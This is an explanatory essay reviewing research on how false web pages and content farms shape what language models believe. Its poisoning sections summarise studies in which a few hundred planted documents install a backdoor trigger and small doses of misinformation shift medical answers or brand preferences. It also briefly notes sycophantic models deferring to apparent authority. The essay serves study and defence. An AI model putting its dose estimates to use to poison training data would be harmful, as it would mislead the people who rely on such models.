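*TruthfulQA* tested GPT-3 and several other models of the time on 817 questions about popular misconceptions. GPT-3 answered that people who crack their knuckles may develop arthritis. It also named the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction, as the rules that all artificial intelligences currently follow. The best model was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for a person who answered a sample of them.

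Larger models generally did worse. In one family, the largest model was 17 per cent less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When the researchers asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 replied only that you smash a mirror, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. The researchers attribute this to larger models being better at predicting their training text, including the superstitions in it.

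They also tested whether the larger models were only confused by odd wording. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, the larger models did better than the smaller ones. Rephrasing the original questions made little difference. The scoring could also have favoured small models, since "No comment" counts as truthful, but the larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where a model can't avoid the question. These results support the idea of imitation. However, the researchers had discarded many questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, so the scores exaggerate how often it repeated misconceptions in ordinary use.

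The finding about size is now mainly of historical interest. Results were soon added for newer systems, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on people's feedback, and WebGPT, which could look things up. The new techniques raised the scores, though the best model still scored far below the human. This is consistent with TruthfulQA's view that further training would improve truthfulness more than making models larger. Current chatbots get much more post-training than GPT-3 did, so the old pattern is a poor guide to them.

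*TruthfulQA* also can't show how often a false claim must be repeated before a model believes it, because nobody counted how many pages in GPT-3's training data say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, or how many correct that claim.

### One part in 100,000

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced part of The Pile, an open corpus, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered corpus were more likely to spread medical errors, even when the false text made up only 0.001 per cent of the tokens.

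According to TechSpot, the researchers chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and had a chatbot write the false articles. They began by replacing 0.5 or 1 per cent of the relevant text in one field, then reduced the share. At the smallest share, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, and harmful content increased by 4.8 per cent, according to their paper as quoted by Tangermann in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*.

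That is a small effect, but the false articles competed with many other references to the same topics. The Pile refers to the 60 topics more than 14 million times, an average of over 230,000 references per topic. TechSpot also reports that more than 7 per cent of answers contained incorrect information at the smallest dose, but this figure doesn't measure the effect of the false articles without the error rate of a model trained on the original corpus for comparison.

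At the two higher doses, the models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects outside the chosen topics. On the usual medical benchmarks, the altered models did as well as models trained on clean data, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the damage.

Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's output against a knowledge graph, a network of medical terms and the known relationships between them. A program picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks up whether the graph contains the relationship that the answer asserts. This caught 91.9 per cent of harmful content. The check had an F1 score of 85.7 per cent, a figure that combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of warnings that were correct. If F is the F1 score and R the share caught, the share of correct warnings is

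F·R / (2R − F) = 0.857 × 0.919 / (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 80 per cent

so about one warning in five was a false alarm. The check runs almost in real time on ordinary hardware, according to NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital. It works on answers, though, and leaves both the corpus and the model's weights as they were.

Medicine suits this method because experts have already compiled the relationships. A similar check on *Glass Harbour* would need an up-to-date list of every season of every show. If season 3 were missing from the list, it might not exist, or nobody might have added it yet.

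### Is it the share of false text that matters, or the amount?

The medical researchers estimated that the same attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles. Both the number of articles and the amount of training text are 20 times what they used, so the estimate assumes that the effect depends on the share of false text. If so, developers make content farms less harmful just by training on larger corpora, and a few hundred pages about a nonexistent season would hardly matter among trillions of tokens. If the effect depends on the absolute number of pages, a larger corpus doesn't help.

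Graf and colleagues, who had estimated how many planted comments reach a corpus, also trained models on such text. They wrote short questions and answers that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. In each experiment they mixed 40 of these passages into ordinary web text, repeating the passages to make up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of all tokens. The models had from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

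To measure the effect, the researchers swapped the company names in 20 new passages for each pair of companies and checked which version the model rated more probable. Models trained on clean text gave the higher probability to the version that favoured the same company as the planted text 52 to 55 per cent of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to that rate, before and after instruction tuning, a form of post-training on examples of requests and good replies.

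| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% dose | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% dose | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

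At the smallest dose, larger models seem to be more easily influenced. But each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share meant far more planted text for a large model than for a small one. For the 65-million model, a dose of 0.01 per cent comes to

65 million × 40 × 0.0001 = 260,000 tokens

and for the 709-million model, a dose of 0.001 per cent comes to about 284,000. The share differs by a factor of ten, but the amounts are nearly equal, and so are the effects, at 9.5 and 11.1 points. The same thing happens one dose higher. With about 2.6 million planted tokens the smaller model shifted by 18.6 points, and with 2.8 million the larger one shifted by 17.6. Across the table, the effect before tuning rises with the amount of planted text until it levels off at around 20 points, and the share adds little to the prediction.

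If a passage has about 50 tokens, 260,000 tokens means that each of the 40 passages appeared about 130 times.

Much larger models show a similar pattern. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 planted documents to the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text.

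But each of these documents contained a trigger phrase followed by random tokens, rather than a false claim. The models learned to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in a prompt and otherwise behaved normally, whereas a model that believes in season 3 of *Glass Harbour* says so in answer to many different questions. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the result holds for even larger models or more complex behaviour.

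The result may nonetheless be relevant to data voids. Ordinary web text rarely contains the trigger phrase, so even a large amount of it doesn't teach the model a different continuation. Similarly, a corpus might contain billions of pages on other subjects, while the only pages about a third season of *Glass Harbour* are false. Adding more text about cookery or football wouldn't counter the false ones.

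### What survives instruction tuning

In Graf and colleagues' experiment, instruction tuning removed much of the planted preference, and removed more in the larger models. At the highest dose, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40 per cent of the shift and the 1.3-billion-parameter model about 14 per cent. The largest model ended up two or three points above the clean model at every dose, but the experiment used so few test passages that differences this small could be due to chance.

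The format of the planted text also affected how much of the shift remained after tuning. The table covers passages laid out as a chat. Passages without labels, which look most like an ordinary web page, shifted the largest model by 18.2 points before tuning and by −0.3 points afterwards. Passages with "Q" and "A" labels, like the FAQs on many content farms, shifted it by 19.3 points before tuning and by 2.2 points afterwards.

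This is encouraging because the tuning data consisted of general chat and safety examples and wasn't designed to correct anything about cars or aircraft. But the planted text expressed opinions, and a chatbot that learns to give balanced answers about which brand is better will lose a planted preference without learning any new facts. The same training wouldn't help much to correct a false factual claim, such as the wrong date for a season.

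TechSpot reports that neither instruction tuning nor changes to the prompt were effective against the misinformation in the medical experiment. The two experiments differ in their models, doses and tests as well as in the kind of claim, so they don't show that facts in general survive tuning better than preferences. It is still unknown whether later training fails to undo the shift for claims about nonexistent things, which is the fourth step of the suspected path.

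### How many documents make a belief?

Slocum and colleagues tested something closer to belief than a preference between brands. They implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an already post-trained chatbot. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, as if the fact were true. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama further on the mixture.

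The models generally used the implanted claims in practical tasks and defended them in debate. Most of the beliefs also persisted when a prompt told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer according to common sense. The exceptions were mainly claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world, such as a new law of gravity. Claims were harder to implant when the original model assigned them a lower probability. A claim about a third season of a popular drama should therefore be easy to implant, because many dramas get one.

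Slocum and colleagues also repeated the training with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief usually appeared somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or between one and five million tokens. A content-farm page of 600 words has roughly 800 tokens, so a million tokens would take about 1,250 such pages. Few minor shows can have that many. But corpora such as FineWeb can keep a copy of a page from every crawl that collected it, so 100 pages that each appear in a dozen or so crawls would be nearly enough. When the researchers held the length of training constant, a smaller set of documents repeated many times worked about as well as a large one for the more plausible claims.

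These numbers are only a rough guide to pretraining. The false documents made up half of the pages in a short final stage of training, while a content farm's pages are scattered among billions of others. A model may also forget what it learned early in training. Souly and colleagues planted another trigger, which made a model switch from English to German, and the effect slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text.

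Slocum and colleagues began one experiment with poor documents that were vague, contradicted the invented story and contained unfilled placeholders. Making the documents more realistic did much less to make the model believe the story than making them consistent or having them state the claim more directly. Content farms are direct, since they usually put the claim in the title, but they are less consistent. For example, two sites gave different dates for the third season of *Rebelde*. Both treated the season as real, though, so a model could come to believe that it exists without settling on a date.

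The second experiment kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed their variety. When all of them were paraphrases of a single text, the model still affirmed the claim when asked directly, but it was much less likely to use the claim in tasks or reason from it. Since content farms copy one another, they might produce this shallow belief. A model could affirm that *Rebelde* has a third season and still give the episode total for two seasons.

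### When true text competes

These doses are hard to interpret without knowing how much true text there was on the same point. There was a great deal of such text to counter the vaccine articles, but practically none to counter the trigger phrase. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) varied the proportion of true and false statements. They continued pretraining models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 well-known facts, such as that the cheetah is the fastest animal on land, which the false versions changed to the tiger. Each statement appeared in several styles, from encyclopedia entries to forum posts.

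When 10 per cent of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent, the figure was 27 to 33 per cent. At 90 and 100 per cent, it was more than 55 per cent, reaching about 64 per cent in the largest model. (The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for 50 per cent and above, but the detailed results show a lower figure at 50 per cent.) The share of unclear answers stayed about the same, so the models were replacing right answers with wrong ones rather than becoming unsure.

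The rate of false answers is roughly 60 per cent of the dose throughout. The description of the corpus fits two designs, which would explain this differently. If each fact appeared in both true and false versions, the true ones reduced false answers in proportion to their number. But if half the facts appeared only in true versions and half only in false ones, the models changed their answers to about 60 per cent of the falsified questions, and true and false statements never competed in the new text.

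In both cases, earlier training gave only partial protection. The models must have learned from a huge number of pages that the cheetah is fastest, yet many still changed their answers after recent repetition. Under the highest dose, the first clear shift came after about 1,000 training steps. Churina and colleagues put this at roughly 100,000 tokens. Their settings allowed up to 1,024 tokens a step, or about a million in all, but even that is fewer than 20,000 per fact.

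This finding may not apply to an ordinary corpus, because the models trained only on these statements and the training damaged them in other ways. Their scores fell sharply on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick a sensible continuation. At first they gave coherent reasons for their false answers, such as that helium has four protons, but with more training their explanations broke down into repetition. The false beliefs were also weaker in Russian, where the models gave unclear answers more often than in English.

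Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, set up a cleaner contest between true and false text. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so truth had no advantage in numbers. He then calculated

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + ΣP(false))

where the sum runs over all the wrong solutions that his program could have produced. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text gets 50 per cent.

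When the wrong solutions contained random errors, the correct ones got 59.0 per cent in a model with 86 million parameters. Smaller models didn't favour the correct solutions. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the correct solutions got only 48.8 per cent even in the 86-million-parameter model, or 49.3 per cent after Krestnikov adjusted for length. They got 55.6 per cent against a differently designed false rule, so consistency alone doesn't decide the outcome. But in most of these tests, models didn't favour the truth over a falsehood that was equally common and equally regular.

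The owners of the *Rebelde* countdown site also seem to have followed a rule, which was to assume that every show would return and add a year. Real cancellations are much less regular. Correct solutions in mathematics follow rules that a model can learn, which probably helped the model favour them over random errors. A true report that Netflix has cancelled an obscure drama may not have that advantage.

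Writing style could also affect which claim a model believes. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that when training texts conflict, models learn faster from formal texts with few spelling mistakes and tend to favor the claims in them. The preference was stronger in larger models. It should make a model less likely to believe a badly written forum post, but a chatbot can write a false page in formal, correctly spelled English.

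### When nothing competes

A simple model of learning from counts shows why the absence of true text could matter so much. Let F be the number of texts that say the third season exists and T the number that say it doesn't. Before reading any of them, a learner has some expectation from similar shows, which can count as a imaginary texts in favour and b against. The learner's estimate that the season exists is

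(F + a) / (F + T + a + b)

Suppose a and b are both 10, so the learner starts at 50 per cent. After 50 false texts, the estimate falls to 22 per cent if there are also 200 true ones, stays at 50 per cent if there are 50, and rises to 86 per cent if there are none. Language models don't count texts, but the 50 per cent result is close to what Krestnikov found when truth and a consistent falsehood were equally common.

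The same number of false pages should therefore affect a model's beliefs about a nonexistent season much more than its beliefs about vaccines. No experiment appears to have tested this prediction directly. A proper test would keep the number of false texts fixed and vary the number of true texts about the same nonexistent thing from zero upward.

The nearest evidence comes from one group of the false claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted in a model. These were about events after the model's original training ended, so it had seen no text that contradicted them. One was that in January 2025 Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. The researchers trained simple classifiers on a smaller model's internal activity to separate true statements from implanted false ones. The classifiers detected most of the false claims, but none of those about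 later events.

That looks like a stronger effect when no other text contradicts the false claim, but plausibility could explain it equally well. The classifiers also missed three of the five plausible false facts about earlier events, which the original training text did contradict. The false facts about later events had seemed plausible to the model from the start. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and the false version was usually that the event hadn't happened, whereas a content farm asserts that something happened when it didn't. The experiment on the number of documents left out the false facts about later events, so it can't show whether fewer documents are enough when no other text contradicts the claim.

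Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, measured something closer to belief in nonexistent things, though as a side effect of other training. They found that models trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones. They tested 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about one false fact. They named 24 real things and 24 fictional ones, including an invented river called the Ondari, asked whether each was real or fictional, and measured how likely the model was to continue with "real". A model's score is its average probability of "real" for the real things minus its average for the fictional ones, so 1 means it separates them perfectly and 0 means it can't separate them at all.

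The documents weren't about the Ondari River, so the models weren't repeating a claim from their training. Training on one falsehood seems to have made them more confused about what exists in general, much as the higher doses of medical misinformation led to harmful answers on unrelated medical subjects. If scattered false pages have the same effect in pretraining, content farms could confuse models about more than the shows and payments they write about. But training on 10,000 documents about one invented fact is extreme, and the researchers avoided most of the damage when they trained a single model on thousands of different facts and stated the relevant fact before each document.

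A data void also rarely means that there is no evidence at all. Pages that list *Rebelde*'s sixteen episodes are evidence against a third season even though they don't mention one, and what a model has learned about how the US Congress approves spending is some evidence against an announcement of a new payment. This kind of knowledge makes b larger in the formula.

There may also be too few false pages to make a model believe the claim. In the formula, five false texts and no true ones raise the estimate only from 50 to 60 per cent. In the experiments, 100 documents weren't enough to plant even a simple trigger, and implanting a fact usually took thousands. Shows that nobody writes corrections about tend to get few searches, so content farms may not write many pages about them either.

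## Can a model learn to discount unreliable sites?

A language model may do better than a simple count of true and false texts, which gives a content farm's page the same weight as a newspaper article. To predict text well, it has to learn that different kinds of site publish different things. A page headed "Release Date, Cast and Plot" usually announces a new season, whatever the show, while a trade newspaper usually waits until a studio has ordered one. A model that has learned this can continue a content farm's page in its style and still not repeat the claim to a user. If models work this way, many false pages could get through the filters and do little damage.

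### How the same model could give different answers

In the ideal case, a model estimates which kind of source k it is dealing with and averages over the possibilities:

P(continuation | text) = Σ P(k | text) × P(continuation | text, k)

Suppose there are only two kinds of source. When the subject is season 3 of *Glass Harbour*, content farms announce it 90 per cent of the time and newspapers 10 per cent. If the text so far has a 95 per cent chance of being from a farm, the model announces the season with probability

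0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 86 per cent

If the chance of a farm is only 5 per cent, the same calculation gives 14 per cent. Post-training teaches chatbots to answer in a careful style closer to a newspaper's. Such a chatbot could write a convincing farm page about season 3 without believing that the season exists.

Training favours predictions like these because they reduce the training penalty, even though models don't keep an explicit list of sources. But the example works only if the model can recognise a content farm and some other source supplies the 10 per cent.

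### Learning less from a source with a bad record

Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a source's past reliability affects what a model later learns from it. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions of the aliases, such as a statement that "xyz" means Cleopatra, and on questions and answers about them, such as a question about what xyz did, with the answer "queen". Each definition began with one of two random strings that stood for its source. Definitions from the first source always agreed with the answers, and those from the second never did.

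The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. This time both sources were accurate, but the model had no way to check. It later answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition had come from the source with the good record. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 repetitions. The model had learned to predict both sources' definitions equally well but made more use of one source's content. A model can therefore learn to reproduce a text without fully adopting its claims, as the objection assumes.

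The effect became noticeable at about one billion parameters and grew with model size, so it could be stronger in today's chatbots. However, all the text was synthetic, and the researchers list their toy data as a limitation.

Two further results are less reassuring. In one version, the good source defined 95 per cent of its aliases correctly and the rest falsely, and the bad source did the reverse. The model then adopted the good source's false definitions more readily than the bad source's true ones. In the same way, a model might believe a few invented release dates on a site with a thousand accurate recipes. When the researchers added a third source with no record, the model answered direct questions about that source's aliases better than questions about the good source's. They can't explain this, and the good source came out ahead when they did all the training in one stage. But if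 models trust new sources fully, a content farm can avoid the effects of its bad record by moving to a new address.

Slocum and colleagues found little sign of such discounting in more natural text. They rewrote the documents they had used to implant false facts, attributing the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody. These changes made no real difference to how strongly the models believed the claims. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the reason is unclear.

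These documents were also synthetic, though they looked much more like web pages than the aliases did. The two experiments may not conflict. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' training data, one source was always wrong, while the models in the credibility experiment were trained on thousands of documents that all agreed. With that much repetition, credibility may have had little effect. Training on fewer documents would better test whether it matters.

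### Junk text and a marker for the good pages

Unreliable pages could also harm a model that doesn't believe them, by using up its capacity to store facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much models remember from biographies of invented people, which gave details such as birth dates, universities and employers. They converted the facts a model could recall into bits and divided by its number of parameters.

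In the main experiment, one eighth of the training text was useful biographies, and the model saw each person's facts 100 times. The rest was junk biographies drawn from a population of 100 million other people, so many that most never appeared twice. Adding the junk reduced the useful knowledge the model stored by a factor of about 20. With more repetition, the reduction shrank to a factor of 3 at 300 exposures to each useful fact and 1.3 at 1,000, both compared with 100 exposures and no junk.

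Adding a special marker to the start of every useful biography cut the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, even though nobody told the model what the marker meant. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that putting a site name such as wikipedia.org at the top of each page would have the same effect, because a model could learn on its own which sites are worth remembering.

This is good evidence that a model can learn to treat sources differently, but the junk was random rather than false, and it didn't contradict the useful biographies. A biography was "useful" because its facts came up repeatedly, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out as a difference from their own experiment. By that standard, a false release date repeated on 100 websites would also be worth remembering.

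The experiment included a rough equivalent of repetitive content farms, in the form of junk about only 1,000 people, whose facts therefore recurred constantly. This junk did no harm to the model's useful knowledge. Repetitive content farms may likewise take up little of a model's memory, but the danger is that the model remembers what they repeat.

### Training with web addresses

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) later tried the site-name idea on real web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They put a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" above each page in the DCLM corpus and trained the model to predict only the page, not the address. For the last tenth of training they left the addresses out, so that the model would also work without them. Without this step, the model averaged 50.3 per cent on ten benchmarks when tested without addresses, compared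 with 55.7 per cent for a model trained in the ordinary way.

A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with this step averaged 56.7 per cent after 160 billion tokens, while an ordinary model needed 240 billion to do as well. Replacing each address with a meaningless code gave the same average, so the gain must come from knowing which pages belong together, not from what the model knows about a name like Wikipedia. Using only the most common addresses gave a smaller gain, which suggests that the addresses of obscure sites also help.

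The addresses also changed the model's answers. On a test of common-sense questions without worked examples, the same model with the same weights got 60.9 per cent right when the prompt began with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6 per cent when it began with the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. Among results from models trained on real text, this comes closest to the mechanism in the objection. An ordinary model hardly responded when the researchers put made-up but suitable addresses before the benchmark questions.

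It is less clear that addresses prevent false beliefs. On TruthfulQA, one of the ten benchmarks, which tests for popular misconceptions, the score rose from 35.2 to 38.5 per cent. But the ordinary model with more data reached 37.8, and the researchers trained each model only once. They suggest that the overall gain may come from the model learning to prioritise useful sources, or just from it organising what it learns better, without learning which sources are good.

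Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) found a similar speed-up in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, but only when the test prompt included five worked examples. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. With the examples, models trained with full addresses did as well after 60 billion tokens as models trained without addresses after 100 billion. Without the examples, the average scores after 100 billion tokens were nearly equal, at 46.9 and 46.7 per cent. The researchers also tried Gao and colleagues' two-stage method and couldn't reproduce its gain, possibly because their data, models and test software were different.

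The dependence on longer prompts is consistent with an experiment on artificial grammars in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025). A model that is given the source during training gets less practice at inferring it from the text, and does worse when the prompt is too short to reveal the source, as a question like "When is season 3 of Glass Harbour out?" may be.

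Instead of an address, a developer could attach a quality score to each page, or a label to pages that a search-demand filter has flagged. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found that FineWeb-Edu's scores for educational value sped up training about as much as addresses did when given to one decimal place, but whole-number scores didn't speed it up. However, low-scoring pages had been removed from the corpus before training, so these models had little chance to learn about content farms.

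None of the experiments with addresses planted a false claim on an unreliable site and checked whether the model believed it. This test would be fairly easy to add to any of them.

### Why content farms are a hard case

Most developers discard a page's web address, author and date, which Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi describe as normal practice. A model trained this way has to recognise a content farm from the text alone. It can probably recognise a clumsy one, but quality filters remove the clumsiest pages first, so the content farm pages that reach the model are those that look most like reliable pages.

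A model also needs to learn that a farm is unreliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model could do so because the bad source's definitions contradicted the answers. The countdown site that gave July 2024 for *Rebelde* also gave dates for popular shows, and the real dates for those are widely available online. A model might learn from them how often the site is wrong, and then discount its *Rebelde* date even if no other page mentioned a third season. I think this is the best case for the objection, but it requires the model to tell which pages came from the site. That would work badly for a farm like the Slovak one, which has thousands of hosts.

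A model may keep accepting a false claim even after it learns a conflicting one from another source. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and then on different answers. The models gave the new answer when asked for the cure, but often said yes to both answers when asked whether each was correct. The researchers point out that no training text had said the old answer was wrong, and that real corrections rarely do so either. A model could therefore give Netflix's date for a show and still confirm the countdown site's date to a user who mentions it.

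For a season that doesn't exist, there may be no other source at all. In the example with two kinds of source, newspapers announced season 3 of *Glass Harbour* only 10 per cent of the time because some had reported its cancellation. If none had, the model would have to guess what a newspaper would write, probably from other dramas. Suppose it guesses 60 per cent. Then even with only a 5 per cent chance that the text is from a farm, it announces the season with probability

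0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6 ≈ 62 per cent

The model still gets the answer wrong after discounting the farm almost completely, because discounting removes the farm's influence without supplying the missing fact. To answer well, the model would also have to indicate that it lacks the information.

### Dubious pages in the prompt

Chatbots that search the web need a different skill. They have to discount an unreliable page while reading it in the prompt, usually with its address. A model could be bad at this and still have learned little from content farms in training, or be good at it and have learned a lot from them.

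In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) measured this skill with invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so that the models couldn't already know the answers. They had a chatbot write about each one in the style of various sources, from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction. In each prompt, they gave the sources' addresses, included some irrelevant web pages and told the model to ignore anything untrustworthy.

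In the simplest task, the only page with an answer was a dubious one, and the model was supposed to say that it didn't know. In another, an encyclopedia article gave a slightly different answer. In a third, the model had to write a summary using only the reliable page. These are the error rates for fan fiction, in per cent:

| Model | Question, fan fiction only | Question, with encyclopedia | Summary, with encyclopedia |
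|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 24.3 | 29.5 |
| o4-mini | 96.7 | 2.3 | 33.5 |
| o3 | 99.8 | 2.8 | 48.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

The first column is the closest to a data void. When o3 had only a short story, it almost always took its answer from the story, but it was nearly always right when it had a better page. The wiki of fans' film ideas that misled Google about *Encanto 2* was a source much like the short story.

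The models could identify the better sources when asked, so an inability to judge sources wasn't the main problem. Gemini's plan for one summary described fan fiction as creative writing and not a factual source, but the summary included a grant programme that appeared only in the story. The test is partly artificial, since the models sometimes identified the subjects as possibly fictional. Most models did somewhat worse on real news articles into which the researchers had inserted conflicting details, such as the colour of somebody's shirt.

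All these models date from 2025 or earlier. A larger test from July 2026 covers only slightly newer models, up to GPT-5. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a real news outlet had given a different figure. A sensible reader would change their answer more for a reliable outlet. Given two outlets, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable one 51 or 52 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. An outlet's popularity influenced them slightly more than its reliability did, and newer and larger models were no better at judging outlets.

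Newer models got better at keeping an answer that was already right. GPT-5 kept its correct answer 92 per cent of the time. That protects a user who asks about a well-known show, but the model may have no correct answer to keep if the show is obscure.

Other work suggests that models respond to cruder signs of authority. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), the same false claim swayed models more when it came from an apparent expert than from the user, and a result from a lookup tool was especially persuasive. If models treat search results in the same way, a content farm's page gains credibility just by appearing in them. Warnings also have less effect than they should. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards a predictor's answer on multiple-choice questions even when the prompt stated that the predictor was never right.

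Content farms may be especially hard to judge because they are not obviously good or bad. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tests AI agents on a set of artificial websites. It left out sites of medium credibility after pilot runs in which models struggled to tell them from the rest.

Instructions can improve some of this. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate each outlet before answering, the models' ratings correlated moderately with experts' (0.41). But the correlation between an outlet's actual reliability and how far the models changed their answers rose only from about 0.03 to 0.09.

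## When a model says a nonexistent thing is real, where does the claim come from?

Ahdritz and Kleiman knew where their models' false answers came from because they had put the fan fiction in the prompt. Outside an experiment, anyone who gets a false answer from a chatbot has to work out its source. The model may have copied the claim from pages in its training data, inferred it from similar things that are real, accepted an assumption in the question, or found the claim on a web page through live search. Only copying and live search require somebody to have published the claim first.

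### The seahorse emoji

Phones have never had a seahorse emoji. It isn't in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, and a proposal to add it failed in 2018, according to Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026). In 2025 the AI researcher Theia Vogel asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B a hundred times each whether a seahorse emoji exists, allowing only a one-word answer. All three models answered yes every time.

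Longer answers were stranger. ChatGPT would announce the emoji, print a fish or a horse instead, take it back and try again, sometimes at great length. Vogel looked for the reason with a technique called the logit lens. A language model passes its input through many layers, each of which adjusts a long list of numbers, h. After the last layer, every token t in the vocabulary gets a score:

score(t) = w(t) · h

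Here w(t) is the token's list of numbers, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The higher the score, the more likely the model is to print that token. The logit lens applies this last step to h at earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of what the model is about to print. Vogel found that Llama's middle layers were combining something like "sea", "horse" and "emoji".

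*Is there a seahorse emoji?*, a post on the blog wjst.de, quotes Brian Huang's explanation of why the model prints the wrong emoji. When the model is about to print "hello", h ends up close to the list for "hello", which gets the top score. When it is about to print a seahorse emoji, h ends up close to a mixture of "seahorse" and "emoji", but no token matches that mixture, so a near neighbour, such as the tropical fish, gets the top score. The text now has a fish where the seahorse was supposed to be, and the model starts correcting itself.

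This explains why the model outputs a fish emoji, but not why it answers yes when asked whether a seahorse emoji exists. It would combine "seahorse" and "emoji" in the same way if a user simply told it to print one. duncan.dev's *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* quotes two tentative explanations from Vogel for the false belief. One is that many people believe the emoji exists and have said so in the training data. The other is that Unicode has so many sea creatures that people and models both generalize from them to a seahorse.

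Many people remember a seahorse emoji, which they describe as small, with a curled tail and usually facing left. Emojipedia classes this as a Mandela effect, a false memory that many people share. If models copied the belief, it probably came from people reminiscing on forums like Reddit rather than from content farms.

The dates are slight evidence against copying. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* places the start of the online discussion in October 2024, and the first known post about ChatGPT's confusion is from 8 October. ChatGPT was already giving muddled answers by then, so it can't have learned them from a discussion that had only just begun. But somebody may have written about the emoji earlier without getting much attention.

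The details of the wrong answers fit inference better than copying. The AI company Opper has a feature that puts one question to several models and publishes their answers. In Opper's *is there a seahorse emoji?*, from about March 2026, five of six models said no. The sixth, Kimi K2.5, said that Unicode had approved the emoji in March 2020 and gave a character number that belongs to the bison emoji. In another run, Kimi dated the approval to 2018, then withdrew the claim after the other five models disagreed. In a third run, it said no. A model repeating one memorized false page should give the same date each time.

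All six models in a fourth Opper run, which included older models, said the seahorse emoji exists. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, dated it to 2020, as another model had. It then offered a squid and ended up doubting that the seahorse existed, but its answer still counted as a yes. The two models may have taken the wrong year from a common source. But Unicode's 2020 batch contained many animals, including the bison and the seal, so a model that was guessing might also choose that year.

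The joke about the seahorse emoji may itself be why most of the newer models get it right. In 2025 Gemini and Meta AI already answered correctly, and heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that they had information about Vogel's blog post and the false memory. Many pages now say explicitly that the emoji doesn't exist, which is rare for nonexistent things. A model could have learned this one correction without becoming less likely to make similar mistakes. Asking about other animals that have no emoji would be a better test. In September 2025 one Reddit user got a similarly muddled answer by asking about a dragonfly emoji, and hardly any articles say that there isn't one.

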